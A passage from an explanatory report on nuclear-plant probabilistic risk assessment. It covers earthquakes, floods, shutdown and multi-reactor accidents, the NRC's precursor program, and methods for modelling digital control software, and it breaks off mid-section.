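The total is 10.8, or 7 percent of the core damage frequency at full power. About three quarters of it comes from earthquakes between 0.5 and 1.5 g. Weaker earthquakes rarely damage the core, and stronger ones almost always do but hardly ever happen.

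A seismic core damage frequency is only as reliable as the hazard curve used to calculate it, and there may be no local records of the strongest shaking. In the 1980s, NRC staff estimated this frequency for Millstone 3, a reactor in Connecticut, at 6 per million reactor-years with the owner's hazard curves and 100 per million with another set. Adding earthquakes to a PRA corrects a known omission but introduces a large model uncertainty.

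### The plant-by-plant review of the 1990s

In June 1991 the NRC asked plant owners to look for vulnerabilities to fires, earthquakes, high winds, floods and other external events. It published what it learned in *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002).

EPRI compiled the owners' fire submissions and found that about a third of the plants reported a higher core damage frequency from fires than from internal events. If those figures were right, a PRA of internal events alone had a risk coverage, C, below 0.5 at each of these plants, even if it missed nothing else. By the standard Lewis and colleagues used in 1978, fire was a significant omission there. But EPRI warned that owners had made different assumptions and that nobody should draw general conclusions without studying them.

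The earthquake reviews produced fewer core damage frequencies. In a tally of 110 reactors, owners used a seismic PRA for only 41. They used a seismic margin assessment for 65 others and site-specific programs for the remaining four. In a margin assessment, engineers estimate how strong an earthquake the plant would very probably survive. This can reveal a weak tank or a badly anchored cabinet, but it doesn't produce a core damage frequency. For most of the reactors, owners learned more about the weak points but still had no earthquake term to include in the total.

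### Floods

PRA analysts treat floods from burst pipes and tanks separately from floods that start outside the plant. For internal floods, they divide the plant into areas, use the length and type of pipe to estimate how often each area will flood, and work out which equipment the water would reach. In the Level 3 project, the NRC (2022) modeled 23 such scenarios, which together contribute 0.8 accidents per million reactor-years, about 0.5% of the total.

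External floods have had a much larger effect on reactors. On the night of December 27, 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dikes of the Le Blayais plant in southwestern France. The designers had allowed for a high tide and a storm surge but had not allowed enough for wind-driven waves on top of them. Water ran through doors and cable openings into underground rooms and disabled some of one reactor's service water pumps and the emergency injection pumps of two reactors. The storm also cut power lines to the site. The operators kept the reactors cool, and the owner, Électricité de France, reassessed the flood protection at all its nuclear plants. French regulators later expanded the list of flood causes and combinations that owners must consider.

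The flood at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was far worse. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high swept over the site, which was about 10 meters above sea level. It flooded most of the generators, along with switchgear and batteries. Over the next few days, the cores of the three reactors that had been running melted. The owner had protected the plant against tsunamis, but only much smaller ones.

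An external-flood PRA works much like a seismic one, with a hazard curve for water levels and estimates of whether doors, seals and pumps will fail. It must also account for how long the water stays and what staff can do in the warning time, which may be days for a river flood and less than an hour for a tsunami.

Each hazard's share of the risk depends so heavily on the site that a typical figure would not be useful. In the Level 3 project, analysts screened out every external hazard except earthquakes and high winds, so the results include no estimate for external floods. Excluding floods may be right for the reference plant, but that doesn't justify excluding them for a plant on a low coast.

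### Shutdown

A reactor that has been shut down for several days gives off a small fraction of the heat it produces at full power, and early analysts mostly ignored accidents during outages. But an outage also removes protection, because crews take pumps and generators apart, the containment building may be open, and operators sometimes drain most of the water above the core.

These conditions combined at the Vogtle plant in Georgia on March 20, 1990. One of its reactors was partway through a refueling outage, with its water level low and one of its two emergency generators dismantled for maintenance. A truck in the switchyard backed into a support for a power line and cut the supply to the reactor's safety equipment. The remaining generator started and then stopped. The equipment had no power for 36 minutes, during which the cooling water warmed from about 90 to 136 degrees Fahrenheit.

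The NRC then studied outages across the industry and commissioned detailed shutdown PRAs of the Surry plant in Virginia and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. These PRAs treat an outage as a series of operating states, each with its own water level, available equipment and time until the water would boil if cooling were lost. Some initiating events, such as draining too much water by mistake, occur only during an outage.

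In the Level 3 project, internal events during shutdown contribute 13 accidents per million years. Cooper and colleagues found that the largest share came from states in which the cavity above the reactor is full of water. Operators then have a long time to respond, but the risk is still high because so much equipment is out for maintenance. The best-known danger, the period when the water is down to the middle of the main coolant pipes, ranked lower.

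Shutdown adds about 9 percent to the core damage frequency from all hazards at full power, but about 31 percent to the expected economic damage within 50 miles of the plant. That damage averages $72,000 a year for internal events during shutdown and $230,000 a year for all hazards at full power. A PRA that omits shutdown could therefore have a high C for core damage and a noticeably lower C for economic damage.

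### Several reactors at once

Most PRAs treat a reactor as if it stood alone on its site. An early exception was a 1983 analysis that considered accidents at both reactors planned for Seabrook, New Hampshire. The Fukushima accident made multi-reactor accidents hard to ignore. One tsunami disabled equipment at several reactors, and operators had to deal with three melting cores while explosions and radiation from one building delayed work at neighboring ones.

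For the Level 3 project, NRC analysts went through the main combinations of failures that lead to core damage at one reactor and asked how likely the other was to fail as well. An earthquake shakes both, so they usually assumed that identical equipment would fail at both. For most other common-cause failures, they assumed a 20 percent chance that the failure would extend to the second reactor. They chose pessimistic values because there are few real cases to learn from.

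They estimated that accidents damaging both reactor cores would occur 13 times per million years. The project's main reports give a core damage frequency of 151 per million years for one reactor. If the two reactors failed independently, the chance of core damage at both in the same year would be 0.000151 × 0.000151, more than 500 times smaller than the estimate. Double accidents equal about 9 percent of the one-reactor frequency in those reports. Cooper and Kuritzky give 10 to 15 percent, but they use a total of 125 per million.

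The causes of double accidents, which damage both reactors' cores, rank differently from those of single accidents. Earthquakes contribute 7 percent of one reactor's core damage frequency but 53 percent of the frequency of double accidents. The share of accidents damaging one core that also damage the other rises from about 6 percent in the weakest band of earthquakes to nearly all above 1.1 g. Fires contribute 41 percent of one reactor's core damage frequency but about 2 percent of the frequency of double accidents.

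Across the whole site, accidents that damage at least one core occur 151 + 151 − 13, or 289, times per million years. Subtracting the 13 avoids counting double accidents twice.

The project also covers the pools that hold used fuel, which caused great concern during the Fukushima accident. Across all hazards and operating modes, the pools contribute about 0.6 releases per million years, compared with about 160 for one reactor at full power. Earlier studies' known omission of the pools therefore left out only a small share of the release frequency, at least at this site.

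### How far the total rises

The project's main results describe the plant as it was in 2012. In the volume on fires and external events, Cooper and colleagues also recalculated them with newer equipment, mainly better coolant pump seals and FLEX, the portable pumps and generators that American plants acquired after Fukushima. The figures below are core-damaging accidents per million years for one reactor. The full-power figures are per year of operation and the shutdown figure is per calendar year, which hardly affects the comparison.

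| Source of accidents | Plant in 2012 | With newer equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events and internal floods | 65 | 27 |
| Internal fires | 61 | 53 |
| Earthquakes | 11 | 8.5 |
| High winds | 14 | 4.8 |
| **Total at full power** | **151** | **93** |
| Internal events during shutdown | 13 | 6.3 |

For the 2012 plant, the total at full power is 2.3 times the figure for internal events and floods, and including shutdown raises this to 2.5 times. A PRA limited to the first row would have had a C of at most about 0.4. It would also have put the plant below the NRC's benchmark of 100 core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years, while the wider total is above that benchmark.

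The newer equipment made the plant safer but the narrow PRA less complete. It cut the figure in the first row by 58 percent but the figure for fires by only 13 percent, because it mainly helps with losses of power and cooling water and is less likely to work after a fire. The total including shutdown is now 3.7 times the first row, so C for the narrow PRA is at most about 0.27. Owners naturally reduce the risks that their models include, so a model's coverage can fall as the plant improves.

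Even this study has known omissions. Its scope nominally includes every hazard in every operating mode, but for shutdown the analysts modeled only internal events, so the table has no figure for a fire or an earthquake in that mode. The NRC also excluded sabotage and terrorism from the start.

### Whether the added estimates are too high

Many specialists think that fire PRAs overestimate risk. According to SoTeRiA's *Fire Risk Analysis*, an overview by a University of Illinois research group, experts consider this the main gap in the current method. One cause is the way analysts fill gaps in their information. For example, if they don't know where a cable runs, they may assume that the fire destroys it. Overestimates can be large. At the first plant in the arcing-fault comparison, a better method cut the estimate by a factor of six.

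Omissions can also make a model's total risk estimate too high. *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) presents specialists' list of 133 sources of uncertainty in PRAs of fires, earthquakes, shutdown and radioactive releases, including 59 for fire. Under completeness, the specialists gave a high rating to actions operators could take to restore equipment after a fire. A model that leaves out these actions omits a way for the accident to end safely.

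These criticisms would narrow the gap in the Level 3 results but not close it. If the true figure for fires at the 2012 plant were a third of the estimate, the total at full power would be about 110, or 1.7 times the figure for internal events and floods. Without any fires, the total would still be 1.4 times that figure. Fire estimates can also be too low, as they were at the second plant in the arcing-fault comparison.

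The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, accepts the project's results in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report* (2026), but argues that they don't justify requiring multi-unit, shutdown or full Level 3 PRAs at existing plants because the risk to the public is so far below the NRC's safety goals. On the project's figures, the risk that someone living within 10 miles will die of cancer from an accident at the 2012 plant is about a thirtieth of the NRC's limit, and doubling it would still leave it at about a fifteenth.

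That is a fair reason not to repeat the whole exercise at every plant. It is a weaker reason for decisions that depend on core damage frequency, because widening the scope raised the reference plant's estimate above the benchmark. The argument also relies on one site, chosen partly because its owner volunteered the information, and other sites may be more exposed to earthquakes or floods.

### Known hazards and unknown mechanisms

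Engineers knew about almost everything that the models in this history left out. They knew about fires, earthquakes, floods and shutdown accidents but thought the risk from them was small. They also knew about multi-unit accidents but rarely included them, because that required large models and data on shared failures, and hardly any such data existed.

The growth from 65 to 151 therefore measures how much risk can come from known classes that analysts have set aside. It is poor evidence about the size of unknown omissions, which could be smaller or larger.

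The most likely examples of unknown omissions are specific mechanisms within these familiar classes. At Fukushima, reactor 4 had no fuel in its core when the tsunami hit, yet its building exploded four days later. The owner concluded that hydrogen from reactor 3 had flowed into the building through ventilation pipes that led to a shared exhaust stack. That path seems to have been missing from the plant's risk analyses. An analyst who had added "accidents at several reactors" to the list would still have had to identify that hydrogen could move between buildings through these pipes.

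## Checking the model against near misses

The hydrogen path at Fukushima was discovered only when a building exploded. Other hidden mechanisms first appear in incidents that harm nobody, and analysts can use those incidents to check whether a PRA includes the mechanisms. The NRC has collected such incidents since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. A precursor is a real event that would have become an accident if there had been further failures.

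The NRC set up the program in response to the 1978 report by Lewis and colleagues. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed why it was needed, because a similar failure had already occurred at another reactor. In September 1977, a relief valve on the cooling system of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, but the operators recovered. Eighteen months later, a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there misread the situation and shut off the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The NRC now estimates that the 1977 incident had a 7 percent chance of leading to core damage.

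The program is still running. Its latest yearly report is the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### How the NRC scores an incident

Plant owners must send the NRC a licensee event report after certain kinds of failure. NRC staff screen every report against qualitative criteria and analyze the ones that remain, along with serious problems that inspectors find. For each, they calculate one of two probabilities, depending on what happened.

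If there was an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event and everything that actually failed. In the calculation, equipment that worked or wasn't needed keeps roughly its ordinary chance of failing.

If equipment was broken but no initiating event occurred, they calculate the increase in core damage probability:

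increase = (F₁ − F₀) × T

F₁ is the core damage frequency with the equipment broken, F₀ is the normal frequency, and T is how long the problem lasted, capped at one year.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally defines a precursor as an event with a score of at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. A precursor is "important" if it scores at least 10⁻⁴ and "significant" if it scores at least 10⁻³.

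Suppose that a storm cuts off outside power at a fictional plant while a crew has one of the two diesel generators in pieces. Three more things must go wrong before the core is damaged. The other generator must fail (probability 0.01), the steam-driven pump must fail (0.05), and the operators must fail to restore power in time (0.4):

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0002

The storm is an important precursor. The calculation doesn't include how often such storms happen, because this one has already happened. With both generators available and failing independently, the score would have been a hundred times lower, at 2 in a million. But if the first generator had broken down because of contaminated fuel, the second might well have the same problem. Raising the second generator's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.05 would bring the score to 0.001 and make the event a significant precursor.

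Now suppose there is no storm, but inspectors discover that one generator has been broken for 90 days. The plant loses outside power 0.04 times a year. With the generator broken, this scenario causes 0.04 × 0.0002 = 0.000008 core-damaging accidents per reactor-year, or 8 per million reactor-years, compared with 0.08 per million normally. Multiplying the difference by 90/365 gives an increase in the probability of core damage of about 2 in a million, just enough to count as a precursor.

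Real events can score much higher than the fictional storm. At Catawba 2 in South Carolina in February 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm and the plant lost outside power. Both diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them to the equipment it supplies. The operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to close the breaker. The NRC scored the event at 2 × 10⁻³.

For initiating events, the threshold can be well above one in a million. The NRC uses the plant's own score for a permanent loss of its main feedwater and condenser cooling if that score is higher than one in a million, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list. In March 2024, a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. The event's score was 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so it does not count as a precursor.

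### Davis-Besse in 2002

Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, has the highest score since 1991. In early 2002, the owner found cracks in the nozzles that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked out and eaten a cavity through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure.

If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its high-pressure injection pumps to replace the lost water. Once the supply tank ran low, the pumps would have had to reuse water collecting in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. But the building's paint was not qualified for accident conditions, and paint flakes and other debris could have clogged the sump. The pumps also had a design flaw that could have disabled them. Engineers identified the sump problem in September 2002 and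 the pump problem in October, months after they found the cavity.

The NRC treated these conditions as one event because they all existed at once. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) gives the final result, an increase in core damage probability of 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. That is about a hundred times the yearly core damage probability that plant owners estimated for an average American reactor in the 1990s.

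The analysis took until March 2005. No standard model could estimate the probability that a corroded lid would burst, so the NRC had to commission laboratory work on the damaged steel. The plant's PRA did not explicitly model this combination of failures.

### Recent results

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports for 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 of them and analyzed the other 24. Nine of those were precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection finding with no event report. Six of the ten involved faults affecting emergency diesel generators. None of the final scores was above 10⁻⁵.

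From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. The rate showed no statistically significant trend over the decade, although it fell for boiling-water reactors. The last three years had 16 diesel-generator precursors, matching the record set in 1990–1992.

The number of precursors is a poor guide to their combined risk. Two losses of outside power account for about 65 percent of the decade's total and the other 72 precursors make up the rest, so one bad incident can add more to a year's total than a dozen ordinary ones.

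The NRC's yearly report to Congress also provides some evidence about the most serious events in 2025, because significant precursors are among the events the NRC considers for it. The *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal 2025 describes seven events, none of them at a commercial nuclear plant.

### What the PRAs had left out

In the mid-2000s, the NRC listed a "partial check" on the main accident scenarios in PRAs as one aim of its precursor program. Staff compared each precursor with the PRA for the plant where it happened. In *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, Reyes (2004) reports that about 20 percent of the precursors from fiscal 1994 to 2002 involved initiating events or failure modes that the plant's PRA did not explicitly model. The 2005 paper, which covers fiscal 1993 to 2004, puts the share at about 26 percent (43 of 163).

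Most of the increase comes from ten plants with cracked control rod nozzles. Without those ten, the share would be about 22 percent.

Many of the missing failures were oddly specific:

- At Wolf Creek in Kansas, ice crystals formed on the screens of a water intake and disabled part of the emergency cooling water system while a feedwater pump was also out of service.
- At LaSalle in Illinois, concrete sealant that workers had injected into a water tunnel fouled the cooling systems.
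- At Callaway in Missouri, a floating bladder in a water tank was falling apart, and the pieces could have blocked every auxiliary feedwater pump.
- At Oconee in South Carolina, badly calibrated gauges meant that operators following the emergency procedure would never have seen the reading that told them to switch water supplies.

Like the hydrogen path at Fukushima, these were unknown mechanisms inside familiar classes.

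The 26 percent figure is a share of events, so it is closer to a measure of list coverage than of risk coverage, C. The 2005 paper also gives enough information to weight most of the precursors by risk. For this purpose, the NRC counted a lasting defect in every year it had existed, instead of only in the year of its discovery. The split between the three significant precursors below follows from their scores.

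| Precursors, fiscal 1993–2004 | Share of total precursor risk | Explicitly modeled in the plant's PRA? |
|---|---|---|
| Point Beach 1 and 2; D.C. Cook 1 and 2 | 47% | No |
| Davis-Besse; Wolf Creek (1994) | 22% | No |
| Catawba 2 | 5% | Yes |
| The other 156 | 26% | 119 yes, 37 no |

At least 69 percent of the precursor risk came from events that the PRAs did not explicitly model, even though these events were only about a quarter of all precursors.

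The Point Beach nuclear plant in Wisconsin shows why a few events matter so much. Each auxiliary feedwater pump had a valve that kept a little water flowing through the pump when the main path was closed. If the plant lost its compressed air, all these valves would shut, and running with no outlet for the water could destroy the pumps. The relief valves that operators needed for backup cooling used the same compressed air. The flaw had been there since the plant was built, about 30 years earlier.

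These results do not mean that C was only 0.31, because precursor risk leaves out the many small faults that fall below the program's threshold. A rough estimate of C is still possible. The three significant precursors have a combined score of 0.011 and make up 27 percent of precursor risk, so total precursor risk for the 12 years is about 0.041. American reactors ran for about 1,250 reactor-years in that time, which gives 33 expected accidents per million reactor-years. About 23 of these came from the six unmodeled precursors in the first two rows. The owners' own studies in the 1990s had put the average core damage frequency at about 60 per million reactor-years. If that figure left out all 23 and nothing else, C would be 60 ÷ 83, or about 0.7.

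The true value could be higher, because a scenario that is "not explicitly modeled" is not always missing from the PRA. A PRA may include a general probability that all the feedwater pumps fail together and lack only the particular cause found at Point Beach. The NRC cautioned that these precursors did not show a need for explicit modeling. But a general probability would understate the risk at a plant with a defect that makes joint failure almost certain once the air supply is lost.

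C could also be lower than 0.7, because nobody can count defects that are still hidden. Half of the degraded-equipment precursors the NRC identified in fiscal 1997–2004 involved problems that began before fiscal 1997. Each such discovery raises the estimated risk for past years, so the NRC does not use this version of its risk index to look for trends.

Hunter is more encouraging about recent years, reporting that the program has found no new component failure modes or mechanisms. Most of the original design errors may have been found, and the models have improved. But Hunter does not repeat the comparison between each precursor and the PRA for its plant. A plant's model can still omit a familiar kind of pump failure, so his finding doesn't show that the old figure of 26 percent has fallen to zero.

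### The score depends on the model

The program is only a partial check because NRC analysts calculate the scores with their own PRA models. According to the 2005 paper, these models gave core damage frequencies within 15 to 20 percent of the owners' figures. That agreement supports the arithmetic, but two models built in the same way can leave out the same things.

A real failure can reveal a first step missing from the model, but analysts still have to rely on the model for the rest of the path to an accident. At the Hatch 1 reactor in Georgia in 1985, water from a ventilation duct dripped onto an electronics panel in the control room. The water made a relief valve open repeatedly until it stuck, and disabled an emergency cooling system. If analysts give all the other equipment its usual failure probability, they leave out the chance that the water could reach another panel. The more unusual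 the mechanism, the more likely they are to underestimate the probability of an accident.

According to Reyes's 2004 paper, analysts had set aside about 25 percent of the events in the database for 1969–1994 as impractical to analyze, because they lacked information or could not reasonably represent the event in a PRA. They have done this only twice since 1995, after adopting methods such as plant visits and expert judgment. The unscored events from the earlier period may include some of the best evidence of missing scenarios.

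The accident record allows a rough test of the scores. The 2005 paper lists 34 significant precursors from 1969 to 2005, including Three Mile Island at a probability of 1. The scores of the other 33 add up to about 0.5, so if they are right, about half an accident would be expected over the period. The actual number was one, Three Mile Island. That is a reasonable match, but a single accident is weak evidence, because the scores could be wrong by nearly a factor of ten in either direction without making the outcome very surprising. The Browns Ferry fire also contributes 0.2 of the 0.5, and the NRC warns that its older scores may be too high.

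### Incidents that nobody reports or looks for

A precursor program can't score an incident that nobody notices. Even an incident that is noticed may not reach the NRC through the usual reports. The NRC initially listed five precursors for 2023. Inspectors had found all five problems, but four had no event report, so a program based only on reports from owners would have missed those four.

The number of precursors identified also depends on the program's scope. Before about 2000, analysts screened out many potential problems involving fires, earthquakes, tornadoes, internal floods and breaks in high-energy pipes. Reyes's 2005 paper attributes 23 additional precursors to the wider scope that followed. The increase did not mean that the plants had become more dangerous. The earlier check had some of the same omissions that analysts were supposed to find in the PRAs.

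Analysts can also read an account of an incident without trying to score it, and ask what a PRA would have missed. Hurricane Andrew hit the Turkey Point plant in Florida in August 1992 and cut off its outside power for more than five days. It also knocked a water tower onto the fire protection system, blocked the access road and interrupted outside communications. Both reactors stayed safe. A PRA that follows accidents for 24 hours and assumes that help can reach the site would omit much of what made the storm dangerous, even if its figure for power failures was accurate.

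The incidents before the Fukushima accident are a harder test of this approach. In 1991, seawater leaking from a pipe at Fukushima Daiichi flooded a room containing an emergency diesel generator. In 1999, a single storm flooded safety equipment at several reactors at Le Blayais. In December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India, and operators safely shut down the running reactor.

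An analyst scoring the Madras incident with a model that omitted tsunamis would have entered a reactor shutdown and the loss of some pumps. The result would have reflected the ordinary chance that other equipment failed, but not the chance of a higher wave. Someone reading the account could have asked about a higher wave. These three incidents are easy to pick out now, but before 2011 they were among thousands of reports, and none of them combined all the failures of the Fukushima accident.

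Near misses are most informative about accidents that need several separate failures, because some of those failures will usually happen without the others. A single event that defeats every safeguard at once may leave no near misses to study, however large its share of the risk. For example, a dam above a plant might never come close to failing before the failure that causes the accident.

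## Modeling digital control software whose failure modes are not known

A defect in control software can disable several safeguards at once without causing any near misses beforehand. PRA analysts increasingly have to allow for such defects because plant owners are replacing analog electronics with digital systems. One reason, according to NEA's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024), is that the analog parts are obsolete. (The NEA is the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. "I&C" means instrumentation and control, and PSA is another name for PRA.)

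The most important of these systems is the reactor protection system. It reads sensors for water level, pressure and temperature, and sends the signals that shut down the reactor and start the emergency pumps. Analysts have no settled way to estimate how often its software will fail, or to list all the ways it could fail.

### Why software is hard to model

Analysts can estimate a pump's failure rate from the records of similar pumps. Software, unlike a pump, doesn't wear out. A defect is present from the day engineers install the program, but it has no effect until the plant produces an input that triggers it. The same input, with the program in the same state, causes the same failure every time.

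Frequent testing therefore helps less with software than with hardware. Suppose a processor breaks down twice in a million hours, the rate in the NEA's example. If technicians test it every six months, a breakdown goes unnoticed for three months on average, so the processor is broken about 0.4 percent of the time. Daily testing reduces that to about 0.002 percent. But repeating the same test every day won't reveal a software defect that the test doesn't trigger.

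Duplicate equipment protects less against software defects than against independent failures. Suppose a plant has four processors, any two of which can shut down the reactor, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken. The shutdown signal fails only if at least three are broken, which has a probability of about 4 in a billion. But if all four run the same program on the same readings, a defect that stops one will stop them all.

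The list of failure modes is also uncertain. Whereas a pump can fail to start, stop running or leak, a program can send a wrong signal, send the right signal too late, or do what its specification requires in a situation that the specification's writers never considered. Analysts thus face completeness uncertainty about the software as well as parameter and model uncertainty.

### A defect at Turkey Point

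The Turkey Point plant in Florida had a defect of this kind in the early 1990s. Its load sequencers were programmable controllers that started emergency equipment in steps, so that the diesel generators did not pick up the whole load at once. They also tested themselves automatically while on standby.

In November 1994, during a test of the safety systems at one reactor, a sequencer serving the other reactor failed to respond to an emergency signal. The owner, Florida Power & Light, traced the problem to the sequencer's self-test. During some test sequences, a genuine signal had no effect if it arrived more than about 15 seconds after the sequence began. All four sequencers at the plant had the same logic.

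The designer and the independent reviewer had both overlooked an interaction between the self-test and the logic that blocks signals. The sequencers had passed earlier tests because none of those tests combined the right signal with the right moment in the self-test. A fault tree could easily have included "sequencer fails to start pumps", but analysts would probably have given that event a hardware failure rate and treated the sequencers' failures as mostly independent.

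### Whether software has a failure probability

In 1997, a US National Research Council committee reported in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that software engineers disagreed about whether anyone could accurately estimate a failure probability for software, and even about whether software fails randomly. The committee still wanted PRAs to include software failures, because leaving them out would be worse.

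Critics of assigning software a failure probability argue that a program is a design, and designs don't fail by chance. Given the same input and starting state, the program either always works or always fails. Critics add that many software accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, which a failure rate for the code wouldn't capture.

Defenders reply that the randomness lies in the inputs. Nobody can predict exactly when a pipe will break or what the sensors will then read. If a program fails on certain demands, its failure probability is the combined probability of those demands:

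p = sum of P(x) over every demand x on which the program fails

Analysts don't know which demands those are, so they are also uncertain about p itself. In 2009, Brookhaven National Laboratory consulted a panel of experts while studying digital systems for the NRC. The panel agreed that software failure is basically deterministic but that incomplete knowledge of the process justifies treating it probabilistically.

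Under this definition, the probability applies to a program in a particular setting. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. On its first flight in 1996, the rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to convert, and the main and backup units failed in the same way.

The probability is meaningful, as the defenders argue, but calculating it requires knowing how often each kind of demand will occur, including demands nobody has foreseen. Even the estimate for a single component therefore has the same completeness problem as the PRA.

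### One event for all the software

The simplest approach is to put a single event, "the software fails in every channel", near the top of the protection system's fault tree. The analyst gives this event a probability without trying to list its causes. Engineers call it an undeveloped event because the tree has no branches beneath it.

Suppose that a plant loses its main feedwater 0.05 times a year, and that the core suffers damage if the protection software then fails. With a software failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the contribution is:

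0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 per year

That is 5 accidents per million reactor-years. If the probability is really 1 in 1,000, the contribution is 50.

An undeveloped event can cover causes that nobody has identified, much like the "other" line in Kaplan and Garrick's table. However, its probability usually comes from judgment. The event also covers only the software's failure to act, so it omits cases in which the software starts an accident by stopping the feedwater pumps.

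### Lists of failure modes

Analysts who want more detail can use a taxonomy of failure modes. NEA describes one from 2014 with five levels: the whole protection system, divisions, units, modules and basic components. An analyst picks a level, lists the ways an item at that level can fail, and traces how each failure spreads to the system's outputs.

A list of failure modes can be nearly complete at the level of outputs, because a shutdown signal can be missing, late or present when it shouldn't be, and little else can go wrong with it. But as with melted fuel in the Reactor Safety Study, many unknown paths may lead to a known end point. A taxonomy would have covered the Turkey Point failure under "no signal on demand", but analysts could not have learned from it that a self-test could cause that failure.

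### Estimates from development records and tests

In later studies for the NRC, Brookhaven developed two ways of estimating the probability of software failure. The first uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update with evidence. Experts judge how well the developers carried out each phase, from writing requirements to final testing. The network converts those judgments into an estimate of how many defects remain, then combines it with data on how often defects cause failures to estimate the failure probability. According to NEA, the NRC and a Korean institute, KAERI, have worked together on a method of this sort.

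Judging software by how carefully it was developed uses evidence that exists before the software enters service. However, the link between careful development and a particular failure probability rests largely on expert opinion, and good procedures don't help much if everyone has misunderstood what the plant needs.

The second method is statistical testing. Brookhaven's researchers applied it to a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. They used the reactor's PRA to choose accident conditions, simulated the resulting sensor readings, and fed those readings to the control system. This is much better than testing with arbitrary inputs, but the tests will omit any scenario that the PRA omits.

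### Why 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests

Suppose that a program fails on each demand with probability p, and that testers draw demands at random from real operating conditions. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is below p, testers need so many passes that a program as bad as p would have at most a 5 percent chance of achieving them:

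(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 tests without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000. If each test simulates five minutes of plant behavior in real time, 30,000 tests take 104 days. Accumulating 30,000 real demands would take 300 years if 100 plants ran identical software and each had one demand a year.

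If one test in the series fails, the number of tests needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000. If the developers fix the defect, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

Experts can use earlier evidence to reduce the number of tests, but the reduction is only as reliable as their judgment. In a simple Bayesian model, they might judge that their knowledge of the software is equivalent to 10,000 passed tests, which leaves 20,000 to run.

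The tests must also resemble real use, which is a harder condition to meet. Suppose one real demand in 1,000 is of a kind the testers left out, and the software always fails on it. The program can pass all 30,000 tests, yet its failure probability is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit the tests seemed to establish. At Turkey Point, testers who switched off the self-test to get clean results could have run any number of tests without finding the defect. Testers also need a reliable way to recognize a wrong answer, since an undetected failure counts as a pass.

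### Dynamic models

Ordinary event trees put safeguards in a fixed order and usually treat each as a success or a failure. With control software, timing can matter more than these trees allow for. A controller may respond to a stuck valve by opening another one, and the result may depend on the water level at that moment. A dynamic model simulates the plant and its controls together over time, and branches whenever a component changes state. The NRC funded early work on dynamic methods for digital systems.

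Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, count at least eight dynamic methods or tools with published case studies. These studies have produced findings about operator actions and the relative size of different risks that might be less evident in an ordinary PRA. But the simulations produce so much data that analysts have trouble identifying the main contributors to risk. Plant owners also don't know how long a regulator would take to review such a study or what criteria it would apply.

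A dynamic model can reveal a harmful sequence that no analyst wrote down, but only if the simulation contains the sequence's parts, including any software fault involved. To reveal the fault in the Turkey Point sequencers, a model would have needed the actual self-test logic, not a simplified version that worked as intended.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by identifying the harm to be prevented. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also served on the 1997 committee, developed it for systems in which accidents can happen without any component failing.

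Analysts first state the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous:

- not to give it
- to give it
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long

Finally, they look for reasons why each unsafe action might happen, including wrong feedback and flawed requirements.

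For a load sequencer, one unsafe action is failing to start the pumps after an emergency signal. An analyst looking for causes would go through the sequencer's operating modes and might ask what happens if the signal arrives during a self-test. That question is easy to think of in hindsight, but the method at least directs the analyst's attention to the right place.

STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't replace the probability estimates in a fault tree. It is better suited to finding events to add to the tree and conditions to test. It still depends on people thinking of the reasons an unsafe control action might occur, so it can't show that the list of reasons is complete. Analysts have also applied STPA to AI systems.

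### Six models of one system

The NEA's 2024 report describes DIGMAP, a comparison in which six teams built PRA models of the same digital protection system. The plant was a fictional, simplified boiling-water reactor, and the only initiating event was a loss of main feedwater. Its protection system had four divisions, each with two subsystems. The teams agreed on how the system behaved and shared a model of the pumps and valves. They also received the same basic failure data, including a software failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for each module's application program and 1 in 100,000 for its operating system.

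"Basic events" in the table are the individual failures and combinations of failures in a model.

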